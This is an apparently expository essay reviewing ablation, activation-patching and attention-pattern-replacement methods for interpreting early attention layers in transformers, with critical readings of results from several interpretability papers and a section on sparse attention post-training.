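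Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, used mean ablation on a small model that continues sequences of vectors. Each vector is the previous one times a fixed number, plus a fixed vector, and the model has to infer both from the sequence. It has three layers of eight heads. Replacing the outputs of the heads in layer 1 with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. (They count from zero, so this is the middle layer. They didn't ablate the first.)

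They concluded that the layer's outputs don't depend much on its inputs. Whether a doubled error counts as "no effect" depends on what we compare it with. The vectors have 40 components, and the longest vector in each sequence has a length between 1 and 2, so its components are typically 0.16 to 0.32 in size. If the error is an average over components, the typical miss per component grows from 0.010 to 0.014, which is small by comparison. On the other hand, the layer halves the error the model would make without it, as a layer that only refines a good estimate would. The printed figures also have only one digit each, so the true change could be anything from almost nothing to a fivefold increase.

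It helps to report the damage as a share of what the model had to lose:

$$\text{share of skill lost} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L}$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss of a model that ignores its input. The plain ratio $L_{\text{ablated}}/L$ should appear alongside the share, because the share alone makes refinements look negligible.

Bhargav and Gu suspect that layer 1 mostly adds a constant. If so, zero ablation should do much more damage than mean ablation, but they don't report trying it.

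Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, $x'$:

$$h_i(x) \to h_i(x')$$

This is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another. It can find only the parts of the model that deal with what differs between the two texts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them can find the parts that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that recognise English or expect a place name.

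The direction of patching matters too. "Noising" copies activations from a changed text into a run on the original and shows which parts the model needs. "Denoising" copies activations from the original into a run on the changed text and shows which parts are enough to restore the answer. Denoising easily misses early heads. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output isn't enough, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its activation already includes what the head supplied. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, while noising finds both the neuron and the head.

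### Replacing only the pattern

Pattern replacement keeps the values and swaps the attention weights for others that also sum to one:

$$h_i \to \sum_{j \le i} B_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Uniform weights set every $B_{ij}$ to $1/i$, and self-only weights set $B_{ii}$ to 1. Average weights use the mean of $A_{ij}$ over many texts, so they keep any pattern that depends only on position and remove anything that depends on the words. If average weights don't make the model's predictions worse, the model doesn't need this head's weights to change with the text.

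Uniform weights can hurt performance by changing the strength of a head's output, even if the head's choice of tokens doesn't matter. In a text of 100 tokens, they could cut an attention sink's weight from 99% to 1%. The head's output would become about a hundred times as strong, and later layers would receive a signal that did not occur in training. Average weights avoid this because they keep the sink. In heads without a sink, uniform weights tend to shrink the output because different value vectors partly cancel. Shuffling each row's weights among its tokens is a useful extra test because it keeps the row exactly as sparse as it was.

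*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) tested uniform attention weights on a model that fills in missing numbers in a 7 × 7 grid. Each grid has a hidden pattern, because it is a matrix of rank 2, and about 30% of its numbers are missing. The model has four layers of eight heads and attends in both directions. For about 15,000 training steps, it only copied the known numbers and answered 0 for the missing ones, and then its error dropped suddenly.

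At step 4,000, making all the attention patterns uniform left the error on the missing numbers at 0.2236. The test couldn't have shown an effect here, because the model was doing no better than if it always answered 0. The missing numbers are sums of two products of random values between −1 and 1, so always answering 0 gives an error equal to their average square, which is 2/9, or about 0.222. The known numbers are better evidence. The error there was 0.00034 with the original patterns and 0.00032 with uniform ones, so copying didn't depend on where the heads attended.

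The result was very different at the end of training. The table gives the error on the missing numbers, and the last column uses 0.222 as the baseline.

| Heads with uniform weights | Error before | Error after | Share of skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0128 | 0.2183 | 98% |
| Nine in layers 2 and 3 that use only known numbers | 0.0142 | 0.1885 | 84% |
| Six unexplained heads in the first layer | 0.0157 | 0.1038 | 43% |
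| Five unexplained heads in layers 3 and 4 | 0.0143 | 0.0158 | 0.7% |

The six first-layer heads attend almost entirely to the middle row of the grid and a few other places, hardly changing from one grid to the next. Gopalani and colleagues know of no clear reason for this and guess that the heads prepare information about tokens and positions for later layers. Without their patterns the model lost over two fifths of its skill, while the unexplained heads in the later layers made almost no difference. So the lack of an explanation told us nothing about importance. (One head is in both the second and the last row of the table. It seemed to have no structure until Gopalani and colleagues kept the missing positions the same across grids.)

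The six patterns hardly change from grid to grid, so replacing each one with its average would probably do little harm. Gopalani and colleagues don't report that test. The model seems to need these heads to attend to particular places, but those places can probably stay the same for every grid.

They raise the objection that uniform weights may produce activations that don't occur in normal use. To check this, they ran the model on a grid with every sign reversed and patched in the attention outputs from the original grid. A reversed grid is just as likely as the original, so each patched vector is one that could occur in normal use. At the missing positions, the model gave the original numbers with an error of 0.014. This shows that the attention outputs determine the answers. But the patch covered every layer and replaced weights and values together, so it doesn't show how much the first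 layer's pattern contributes.

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) replaced every attention pattern in a model with handwritten ones. The models had learned to follow a chain of pairs, such as from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. Each of the three main models had 12 layers with one head each but used only four of the heads. Muşat gave the idle heads uniform or self-only weights, and gave each useful head a pattern with all its weight on the token it was supposed to attend to. The error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05, whereas always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

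Cutting any useful connection after that raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, with one exception. The first useful head in each model attends to the previous token, and making its weights uniform left the error between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat infers that this head doesn't contribute to the answer directly but helps later heads attend to the right tokens. That is plausible, but the test was poorly suited to measuring such help because the later patterns were apparently already set by hand, so changing the first head couldn't affect where later heads attended. A test of an early head has to let the later patterns change.

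### Cutting entries and patching queries, keys or values

To test one attention entry, researchers can remove it and leave the other weights alone, or remove it before the softmax so that the others grow to fill the gap:

$$h_i \to h_i - A_{ij} f(x_j) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i \to \frac{h_i - A_{ij} f(x_j)}{1 - A_{ij}}$$

For the head at the start of this section, cutting the first token gives 0.20 by the first method and 1.00 by the second. The first method makes the entry look essential, but most of the drop comes from losing 80% of the total weight. The second method has the opposite problem with sinks, because removing one strengthens the rest of the output. If the two methods disagree, the total amount of attention probably matters more than the particular token. A fair test also needs a comparison with removing other tokens. Mahdi and colleagues, for example, removed equal numbers of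 random and heavily attended patches from VGGT.

Activation patching can also separate the causes of a change. We can take only the queries from a second text, or only the keys, or only the values:

$$\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i(x') \cdot k_j(x)}{\sqrt d}\right) f(x_j) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_j A_{ij}(x)\, f(x'_j)$$

The first formula patches the query and the second patches the values. Patching keys works like patching queries, with the roles swapped. Suppose the example head has values 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 and weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on a second text. Patching in both the queries and keys from that text copies its whole attention pattern and gives an output of 1.07. Patching in only the values gives 2.00. The difference between the texts therefore affects the output almost entirely through the values.

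A null result from patching only the queries or only the keys is weaker evidence. A head that attends from "tarian" to "Liber" needs the query and key to match, and patching only one of them can leave the head without any match. Patching also requires the two texts to line up token by token.

These patches are unusually easy to interpret in the first layer of a model that rotates queries and keys, because no query there depends on other tokens. Patching a query therefore shows where the head would attend if the current token were a different word. The resulting attention row is one that a real text would produce, except that the current token's key still comes from the original word.

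Researchers who think they know a head's rule can replace its scores with that rule. Bhargav and Gu thought the heads in their model's last layer attend to vectors similar to the current one. They replaced the query–key product of five of these heads with a random matrix built to measure similarity, and the error stayed at 0.0001. This result fits their rule, but the error would also have stayed the same if the patterns in those heads didn't matter. They could have distinguished these explanations by testing a deliberately wrong rule, but they don't report doing so.

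### When other parts compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would give it a reason to learn such repairs. If the head or layer normally adds $X$ to a logit and other parts replace a share $r$ of it, the measured effect is

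$$(1 - r)\,X$$

Heimersheim and Nanda give about 0.7 as the share found in that work, so the test would show only 30% of the true effect.

The share of a head's effect that gets repaired varies too much to correct for. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, using text from across their training data. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, which would make a useful head look harmful. Part of the repair required no backup head, because it came from the final LayerNorm, which divides by a different number once the head's contribution is gone.

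When an early head is removed, any later layer can compensate for the loss. Researchers can prevent this by holding the later layers' outputs at their original values, but that also blocks any effect the head has through those layers, which may be all of its effect. Holding only the later attention patterns fixed causes the milder problem in Muşat's test, because it leaves out the head's effect on those patterns. It's therefore worth also running the test with nothing held fixed, which measures how well the model can manage without the head. The version with fixed patterns measures what the head contributes apart from changing where later layers attend.

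Some heads duplicate one another from the start. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. It could also have been in both places. Write $E(S)$ for the damage from ablating a set of heads $S$, and compare

$$E(\{1, 2\}) - E(\{1\}) - E(\{2\})$$

If either of two heads is enough for the task, ablating one has no effect but ablating both has a large effect. GPT-2 small's first layer has 12 heads, which make 66 pairs and 4,095 groups of any size. Ablating the whole layer first and then dividing it into smaller groups is much quicker than starting with single heads. But the effects of a helpful head and a harmful one can cancel out, so a null result for the whole layer doesn't prove that none of its heads matter.

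### The choice of texts and metrics

A test can only show effects that occur on the texts it uses. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer models to add three-digit numbers and zeroed one head in the second layer. He measured the average accuracy of six models separately for sums with and without carrying.

| Type of sum | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
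| Nothing to carry | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Carry from both the ones and the tens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the head, the models still added the carried one wherever it was needed, but often added it unnecessarily elsewhere. Someone who tested only sums with carrying in both places would have concluded that the head does nothing.

The choice of the second text matters just as much in patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) used denoising to repeat the search for GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. In one version, they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". This replacement missed both heads that signal a repeated name, 0.1 and 3.0, on every metric they used, probably because the new sentence also repeats a name, so part of the heads' signal stays the same. Replacing the second "John" with a third name would remove the repetition.

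In the other version, Zhang and Nanda added strong random noise to the vector for the second "John". The fuzzy first-layer head 0.10 then seemed to make the model worse, although the original study found that it helps. The head's usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise affects early layers most because those layers receive the noisy vectors directly. They recommend replacing words instead, which keeps the input natural.

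The effect of removing a head also depends on when in training it is removed. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a four-layer model on a task in which one token indicates which of 20 possible answers is right. For thousands of steps the model ignored that token, and its loss stayed near $\ln 20$, or 3.0. While the loss was falling, zeroing one first-layer head raised it by 1.72, more than zeroing any other head did. Zeroing the same head before the model began to use the token could hardly have affected the choice between answers. Most of these results come from a single training run.

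The metric can change a conclusion even when the intervention stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and a head adds 2 to the logit of the right one. If the right answer's logit is 6 higher than the wrong answer's with the head in place, removing the head lowers the right answer's probability from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it is only 1 higher, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, although the logit difference falls by 2 in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the logit difference most. They warn that in denoising, a patch that breaks the model can look helpful because it makes the model less confident in the wrong answer. Checking each answer's logit separately reveals this.

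Accuracy hides any change too small to alter the answer. KL divergence registers any change in the predictions, including those that have nothing to do with the task:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, P') = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are the predictions before and after the intervention. For an early layer, it also makes sense to measure something inside the model, such as how much attention a later head gives to its usual target. If that attention changes but the answer doesn't, the early layer did affect the later head, and something else compensated for the change.

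### Retraining without the layer

A model may depend on an attention pattern that a differently trained model wouldn't need. Write $L(\theta, B)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ and its early attention pattern fixed to $B$, and $\theta^*$ for the weights of the original model. Then

$$\min_\theta L(\theta, B) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, B)$$

The right-hand side is the loss after ordinary pattern replacement. The left-hand side is the best loss that retraining with the fixed pattern could reach, though real training may not reach it. If replacement raises the loss a lot but retraining removes the increase, the original model relied on the pattern even though the task didn't require it. The bracket models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention show that a task may not require a learned pattern, but models trained in the ordinary way may still rely on theirs.

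If researchers remove a whole layer before retraining, they also remove parameters and one step of computation. A more precise test is to keep the layer, fix its attention pattern, and let it learn its values. Researchers should train several models of each kind from different random starts.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, got different answers from ablation and retraining. They studied why language models get worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training, around when specialised attention heads appear. First they switched off one head at a time by setting all its attention weights to zero, which is zero ablation because the rows no longer sum to one. In one small model, removing induction heads tended to improve the match with one set of reading times, but the results were inconsistent across models,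 checkpoints and datasets. When they instead discouraged specialised heads from forming during training, the decline was smaller. They concluded that these heads do more harm by changing what the model learns afterwards than through their attention patterns. Ablating a finished model can't detect that effect on learning.

### An order of tests

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of a model and then moving to smaller ones. For an early attention layer, the following order also leaves the most demanding tests until last.

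1. Collect a wide range of texts on which the model does well, and measure its loss, a baseline loss and at least two other metrics. Without any skill to lose, the model will pass every test.
2. Zero the outputs of the whole layer, then replace them with their averages. Leave all later layers free to respond.
3. Keep the layer's values and replace its patterns, first with average weights and then with uniform or shuffled ones.
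4. Repeat these tests on groups of heads and then on single heads, and look for heads that matter only together.
5. In the heads that remain, cut the largest entries by both methods and compare the damage with that from cutting other entries.
6. Patch queries, keys and values separately between matched texts, in both directions. Then repeat the main tests with later patterns held fixed to see how much of the effect comes from steering.
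7. Retrain with a fixed pattern if the claim is about what the task requires and not just about this model.

After the fourth step, the combination of results usually suggests what each head contributes.

| Zero output | Mean output | Average weights | Uniform weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm | the texts don't need the head, or other parts compensate |
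| no harm | no harm | no harm | harm | the pattern keeps the head quiet, as with a sink |
| harm | no harm | no harm | no harm | the head supplies a constant |
| harm | harm | no harm | no harm | the model needs the information but not the choice of tokens |
| harm | harm | no harm | harm | the model needs a fixed preference for certain positions |
| harm | harm | harm | harm | the model needs weights that change with the text |

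Only the last row requires a rule that predicts attention from the words of each text. For the two rows above it, a list of average weights or a plain average can replace the pattern in an explanation, at least for the kind of text the researchers tested.

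## What the tests find in language models

Removing the first attention layer of a language model usually does much more damage than removing a later one. Replacing attention patterns while keeping the values tends to do less harm, but researchers have mostly tried this on whole models, so we can infer little from the results about the early layers in particular.

### Removing one attention layer

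In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) deleted the attention output of one layer at a time from trained models. In GPT-2, on four collections of text, deleting the first layer's attention output raised perplexity far more than deleting any later layer's. They repeated the test on three larger models, using Wikipedia articles for LLaMA2-7B, program code for CodeLLaMA-34B and image captions for LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision. The table gives the perplexities.

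| Model | Intact | Without the first attention layer | Without one later layer (average) | Without any attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 | 5,340 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 | 1,485 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 | 3,996 |

The perplexity of 4.37 reported for LLaMA2-7B without a typical later layer is hard to believe, because it would mean that removing the layer makes the model much better. Kim and colleagues divide by this number to conclude that removing the first layer is 7.9 times as bad as removing a later one. Compared with the intact model, removing the first layer still raises perplexity a lot, by a factor of 4.7.

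Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a factor of 4.7 adds about 1.5 to the loss. Removing all the attention adds about 6.6. The first of LLaMA2-7B's 32 attention layers therefore accounts for 23% of that damage by itself. The same calculation gives 14% for CodeLLaMA and 10% for the vision model. (The effects of single layers needn't add up to the effect of removing them all, so these shares are only a rough guide.)

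In tests on LLaMA2-7B, the loss responded 5.9 times as strongly to a small change in the first layer's attention output as it did for the average later layer. Part of this difference may come from the residual stream, which tends to grow in magnitude as each layer adds to it. The same small change affects a short vector more than a long one.

These are zero ablations, so they also remove any constant part of the first layer's output. Kim and colleagues don't report replacing the output with its average, or keeping the layer and changing only its attention pattern. We know these models depend on their first attention layer, but not whether they depend on which tokens it attends to.

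### Cutting off earlier tokens

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the residual streams of all earlier tokens at one layer with random vectors of the same length, to disturb what the model could read from those tokens. They left the current token unchanged and ran the layers above as usual. They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each. When asked for the capital of a country, the models did about as well as before if the replacement came in roughly the last 30% of the layers, but fell to chance if it came early.

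A milder version of the test stopped updating the earlier tokens at some layer, so all higher layers read the same frozen vectors. On the capitals task, the models didn't need these updates in about the top half of their layers. Other tasks needed them in more layers. Llama2-7B could answer questions about a paragraph with the earlier tokens frozen from layer 20, but Mistral-7B matched its normal score only when they were frozen from about layer 30.

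Attention in the late layers is sometimes necessary too. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from a given layer to the top in Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, its accuracy on sums of single-digit numbers fell to chance no matter which layer they started from.

These tests don't isolate the early layers, because a disturbance at one layer also affects every later layer. Random vectors at layer 5, for example, also corrupt the input to layers 6 to 32. We'd therefore expect earlier disturbances to do more damage even if every layer mattered equally.

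Another of their experiments is more informative about what early attention does. They ran the model on "What is the capital of Italy?" but replaced the residual stream at "Italy" with the one at "France" from another prompt. The answer changed to "Paris" when they did this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, but remained "Rome" when they did it in the last third.

The simplest explanation for the swap's effect is that the last token picks up the country in the middle layers. If the early layers had already delivered the country's identity there, a swap in the middle of the model should have come too late. The last token could also pick up "Italy" early and then overwrite it with "France". If the simplest explanation is right, early attention would matter mainly for what it does at the earlier tokens, such as joining the pieces of a word, which fits what Kamoda and colleagues found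 in GPT-2's first-layer weights.

### Average attention weights

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, changed only the attention patterns, replacing each head's attention weights with their average over many texts. They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three older models that attend in both directions. For each of six tasks, they trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model.

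When Hassid and colleagues replaced every head's attention pattern with its average pattern, scores fell by 8% on average. Replacing the patterns in only half of the heads lowered scores little or not at all, and some models improved slightly. To choose these heads, they mixed each head's real pattern with its average one in proportions learned during training, then picked the heads that relied least on the real pattern.

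For RoBERTa-base, they also replaced the patterns with zeros, which deletes the heads. We can use this to calculate how much of the benefit of attention remains when its weights are fixed.

| Task | Original | Average weights | Heads deleted | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
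| Inference between sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The results behind the 8% figure vary widely by task. Fixed weights keep nearly all of the benefit for finding names but lose three quarters of it for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The paraphrase figure is unreliable because the benefit there is only 0.05. The grammar score falls by 34%, so the paper's statement that no drop exceeds 20% presumably refers to points.

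The classifiers also made the test easier to pass. They had access to every layer of the model, and Hassid and colleagues trained them after replacing the attention patterns, so they could adapt to the change. For tasks about a whole text, the classifier itself combined the tokens, which partly made up for the missing attention.

Fixed weights did more harm when the models had to predict hidden words. For the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models had become too specialised in this task during pretraining to adapt to the change. They cite as evidence ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at a perplexity of about 33, compared with about 7 for the others,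 so its performance had less room to fall. I think it's just as likely that predicting words needs attention weights that change with the text.

Better models lost more when their text-dependent attention weights were replaced, which Hassid and colleagues take as a hint that these models make better use of attention. Some of the extra loss could reflect their higher starting scores. If all models fall to about the same score without text-dependent weights, the ones that started highest must lose the most.

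We can't tell from these results which layers caused the losses. Hassid and colleagues did replace heads from the first layer upwards and from the last layer downwards, but only on the inference task and only to check their method of choosing heads.

### Uniform attention in BERT's early layers

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) made attention uniform in one BERT layer at a time by setting its query and key weights to zero. They then used the layer's output to predict brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. Uniform attention improved the predictions in the first six layers for contexts of up to 25 words, but worsened them in deeper layers, except the last.

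A model that matches brain scans more closely doesn't necessarily handle language better, so Toneva and Wehbe also tested BERT on 13 kinds of grammatical agreement, where it had to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". They report that the models with altered early layers did significantly better on eight of them.

That count uses the best altered layer for each kind of sentence. No single alteration helped much overall. Ordinary BERT averages 88.5% over the 13 kinds. With uniform attention in layer 1, 2 or 6, the average is 88.3%, 88.2% or 88.8%, respectively, and in layer 11 it drops to 86.2%.

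Changing BERT's first attention layer did little harm, even though Toneva and Wehbe replaced its value weights with the identity matrix as well as changing the choice of tokens. BERT seems to need very little from this layer to choose the right verb, or else later layers can make up for the loss.

### One random token per query

Lee and colleagues used the attention weights as sampling probabilities. For each query, a head draws $S$ tokens at random according to these probabilities and averages their values. This gives the right output on average. To find which layers need precision, they cut one layer to a single draw and left the others at 256 draws in Llama-3.1-8B and 16 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

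On school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions, Llama was extremely sensitive to single draws only in its first layer. DeepSeek was most sensitive to them in layers 12 to 18 of its 28, and tolerated them much better in its early and final layers. Lee and colleagues don't explain why DeepSeek's middle layers are so sensitive.

A layer can fail this test just because its attention is broad. Let $\bar v$ be the exact weighted average of the values, $\hat v$ the average of the sampled ones, and $N$ the participation ratio of the row. If the values have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, then approximately

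$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v - \bar v \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar v \rVert^2} = \frac{N - 1}{S}$$

For a row with $N = 16$, a single draw produces an error with 15 times the squared length of the correct output. With 256 draws, the error is only 6% of it. For a very sparse row with $N = 1.1$, even a single draw gives an error of just 10%. (The formula doesn't apply to rows with an attention sink, because a sink's value is much shorter than the others.)

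Llama's first layer may fail the sampling test because the model needs an accurate average over many tokens there, so the failure is not evidence that a few particular tokens matter. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one essential token would pass, since sampling would almost always pick that token.

DeepSeek's first layer was also somewhat sensitive. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let a learning algorithm divide 224 draws among the model's layers, and it gave extra draws to the first layer as well as the middle ones. Accuracy on the maths problems rose to 66%, compared with 52% when every layer got eight draws.

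Another test kept only the $k$ largest weights in each row, in every layer. Llama solved 41% of the maths problems with eight weights per row and 73% with 32, compared with 78% for full attention. The problems and answers averaged about 340 tokens. Eight weights per row were therefore far too few for the whole model, though the test doesn't show which layers needed more.

### Training with fixed patterns

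Hassid and colleagues cite three designs, FNet, gMLP and FLASH, that replace attention with a matrix that is the same for every text. FNet's matrix is fixed in advance, while those in gMLP and FLASH are learned during training. All three designs gave competitive results. But gMLP and FLASH also have gates that strengthen or weaken information depending on the text, so they are still somewhat selective.

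Kim and colleagues found that cutting connections in a trained model can do far more harm than training a model without them. Normally, each feed-forward layer reads the output of the attention layer just before it. When they cut all these direct connections in the trained LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.39 to 892. But a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters that they trained without the connections reached 17.80, almost the same as the 17.75 of an ordinary one. In both cases, the attention output still reached later layers through the residual stream. The two experiments used different models, but that can hardly explain such a large difference in harm.

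They then trained a version in which every feed-forward layer also reads the first layer's attention output. This lowered perplexity to 17.55, and from 14.72 to 14.23 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate test on masked-word prediction, reusing a later layer's attention output worked less well than reusing the first layer's.

Kim and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. A version that kept only the first layer's direct connection reached 17.98, worse than the version with none, so a gap of about 0.2 can apparently appear without an obvious reason. The gain in the larger model is more convincing. It suggests that information from the first attention layer remains useful throughout the network, but doesn't show that the layer needs the particular pattern it learned.

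### Where the results agree and conflict

The experiments changed different things, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | What changed | Layers changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trained models | attention output deleted | one, or all |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | vectors at earlier tokens, or attention skipped | from one layer to the top |
| Hassid and colleagues | weights replaced by averages | all, or a chosen share of heads |
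| Toneva and Wehbe | weights made uniform, values altered | one |
| Lee and colleagues, single draws | weights replaced by one random token | one |

RoBERTa-base is the clearest example, because Hassid and colleagues tested both deleting its heads and holding their attention weights constant. Deleting the heads lowered the model's score on finding names by 35 points, while holding the weights constant lowered it by only 3. About 90% of the model's average attention patterns favoured the current token or its neighbours.

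Results for the first layer conflict more. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B do much worse without their first attention layer, while BERT handled grammatical agreement about as well after a drastic change to its first attention layer. The difference may come from the measures, since perplexity depends on every prediction and the agreement test covers only choices such as "is" or "are". BERT's attention in both directions may also matter. None of these studies ran both tests on the same model, which would help explain the difference. However, Llama and DeepSeek differed on the same test and the same tasks, so sensitivity to changes in the first layer isn't a general property of language models.

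The most useful test of a sparse early pattern without a clear rule would be to replace the first layer's attention weights with their averages and leave the rest of the model unchanged. None of the five studies did this in a model that predicts the next token. The closest test was on Gopalani and colleagues' grid model, which lost 43% of its skill when six unexplained first-layer heads were given uniform attention weights.

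Lee and colleagues give some evidence about individual entries. With 256 independent draws per query in every layer, Llama stayed within four points of its normal accuracy on four tasks with prompts of 8,192 tokens. A token with a weight of 0.001 is missing from 256 draws about 77% of the time, so the model can't depend much on any one such token. But a token with a weight of 0.1 is almost never missing, so this test doesn't show what happens when the large entries that make a pattern sparse are removed.

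## Training models so that attention is easier to read

Instead of interpreting a messy attention pattern, researchers can train the model further and charge it for every attention entry it uses, so that it gives up the ones it doesn't need. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with GPT-2 small and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. (The paper also has the title *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.)

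### A gate for every entry

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so penalising small weights would only make them smaller. Draye and colleagues therefore gave every attention entry a gate $G_{ij}$, which is either open (1) or closed (0). During training it opens at random with probability $p_{ij}$, which depends on the same query and key as the attention weight:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

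Closing a gate doesn't scale up the other weights, so the weights in each row no longer have to sum to one. A head can write nothing by closing every gate in a given row.

In "The dog barked loudly", the dot products for the last token were 2, 6, 0 and 2. The gates open with probabilities of 0.88, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.88, so 3.3 gates are open on average. Suppose training lowers all four dot products by 4. The softmax weights stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between dot products, but the probabilities fall to 0.12, 0.88, 0.02 and 0.12. Usually only the gate for "dog" is open, and the head's weighted sum falls from 3.6 to 3.0. The general level of the dot products, which had no effect in ordinary attention, now controls how many entries a head uses.

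Training minimises the expected number of open gates, as long as the loss $L$ stays at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

The training objective adds $\lambda(L - \tau)$ to the number of open gates. The factor $\lambda$ grows while the loss $L$ is above the target $\tau$ and shrinks while it is below, which increases the relative pressure to close gates. Draye and colleagues also penalised differences between the new model's predictions and the original's, which made training more stable.

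| Model | Text length | Loss before | Loss after | Entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The models performed slightly worse, with perplexity rising by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. A GPT-2 head can use 2,080 entries in a text of 64 tokens, and 0.22% of them is about five entries per head (or nine, if the percentage also counts pairs in which a token attends to a later one), so most rows must be empty. OLMo's heads keep an average of one or two entries per row.

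The gates also changed the attention sink. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token increases after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, attention to the first token occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 (counting from zero) onwards. This fits the finding that models without the sum constraint don't develop sinks, since later heads can now turn off. The early first-token entries remained despite the penalty, so they may do something useful, but Draye and colleagues don't report removing them to test this.

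### What becomes simpler

As a small demonstration, Draye and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention entries. Both had four layers with one head each, and both learned to add correctly. In the model without the penalty, information about each digit spread across all positions. In the model with the penalty, each digit of the answer attended in layer 0 to the digits to be added, and in layer 1 to the carry if there was one. For 38 + 45, the tens digit of the answer would need the 3 and the 4 from layer 0 and the carry from layer 1.

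Here an early layer ended up with a short rule, but the task made that easy. The columns of a sum are always in the same places, and people already know an algorithm for adding them. The sparse model also never had a messy pattern, so the example doesn't show how the penalty changes one.

The evidence from GPT-2 is closer to the real problem. On a copying task, 61 heads accounted for 90% of the original model's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Across all the tasks for both language models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

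Draye and colleagues then built attribution graphs for ten prompts and measured which parts of the attention layers carry each connection. The sparse GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to reach 90% of the attribution. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five late heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original.

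The penalty removed all but about one in 450 attention entries, but the number needed for 90% of the attribution fell only 16-fold. So most of the removed entries probably contributed little, and someone studying the original model could have ignored many of them. I find the drop in the number of heads more convincing, because the penalty isn't based on the number of heads.

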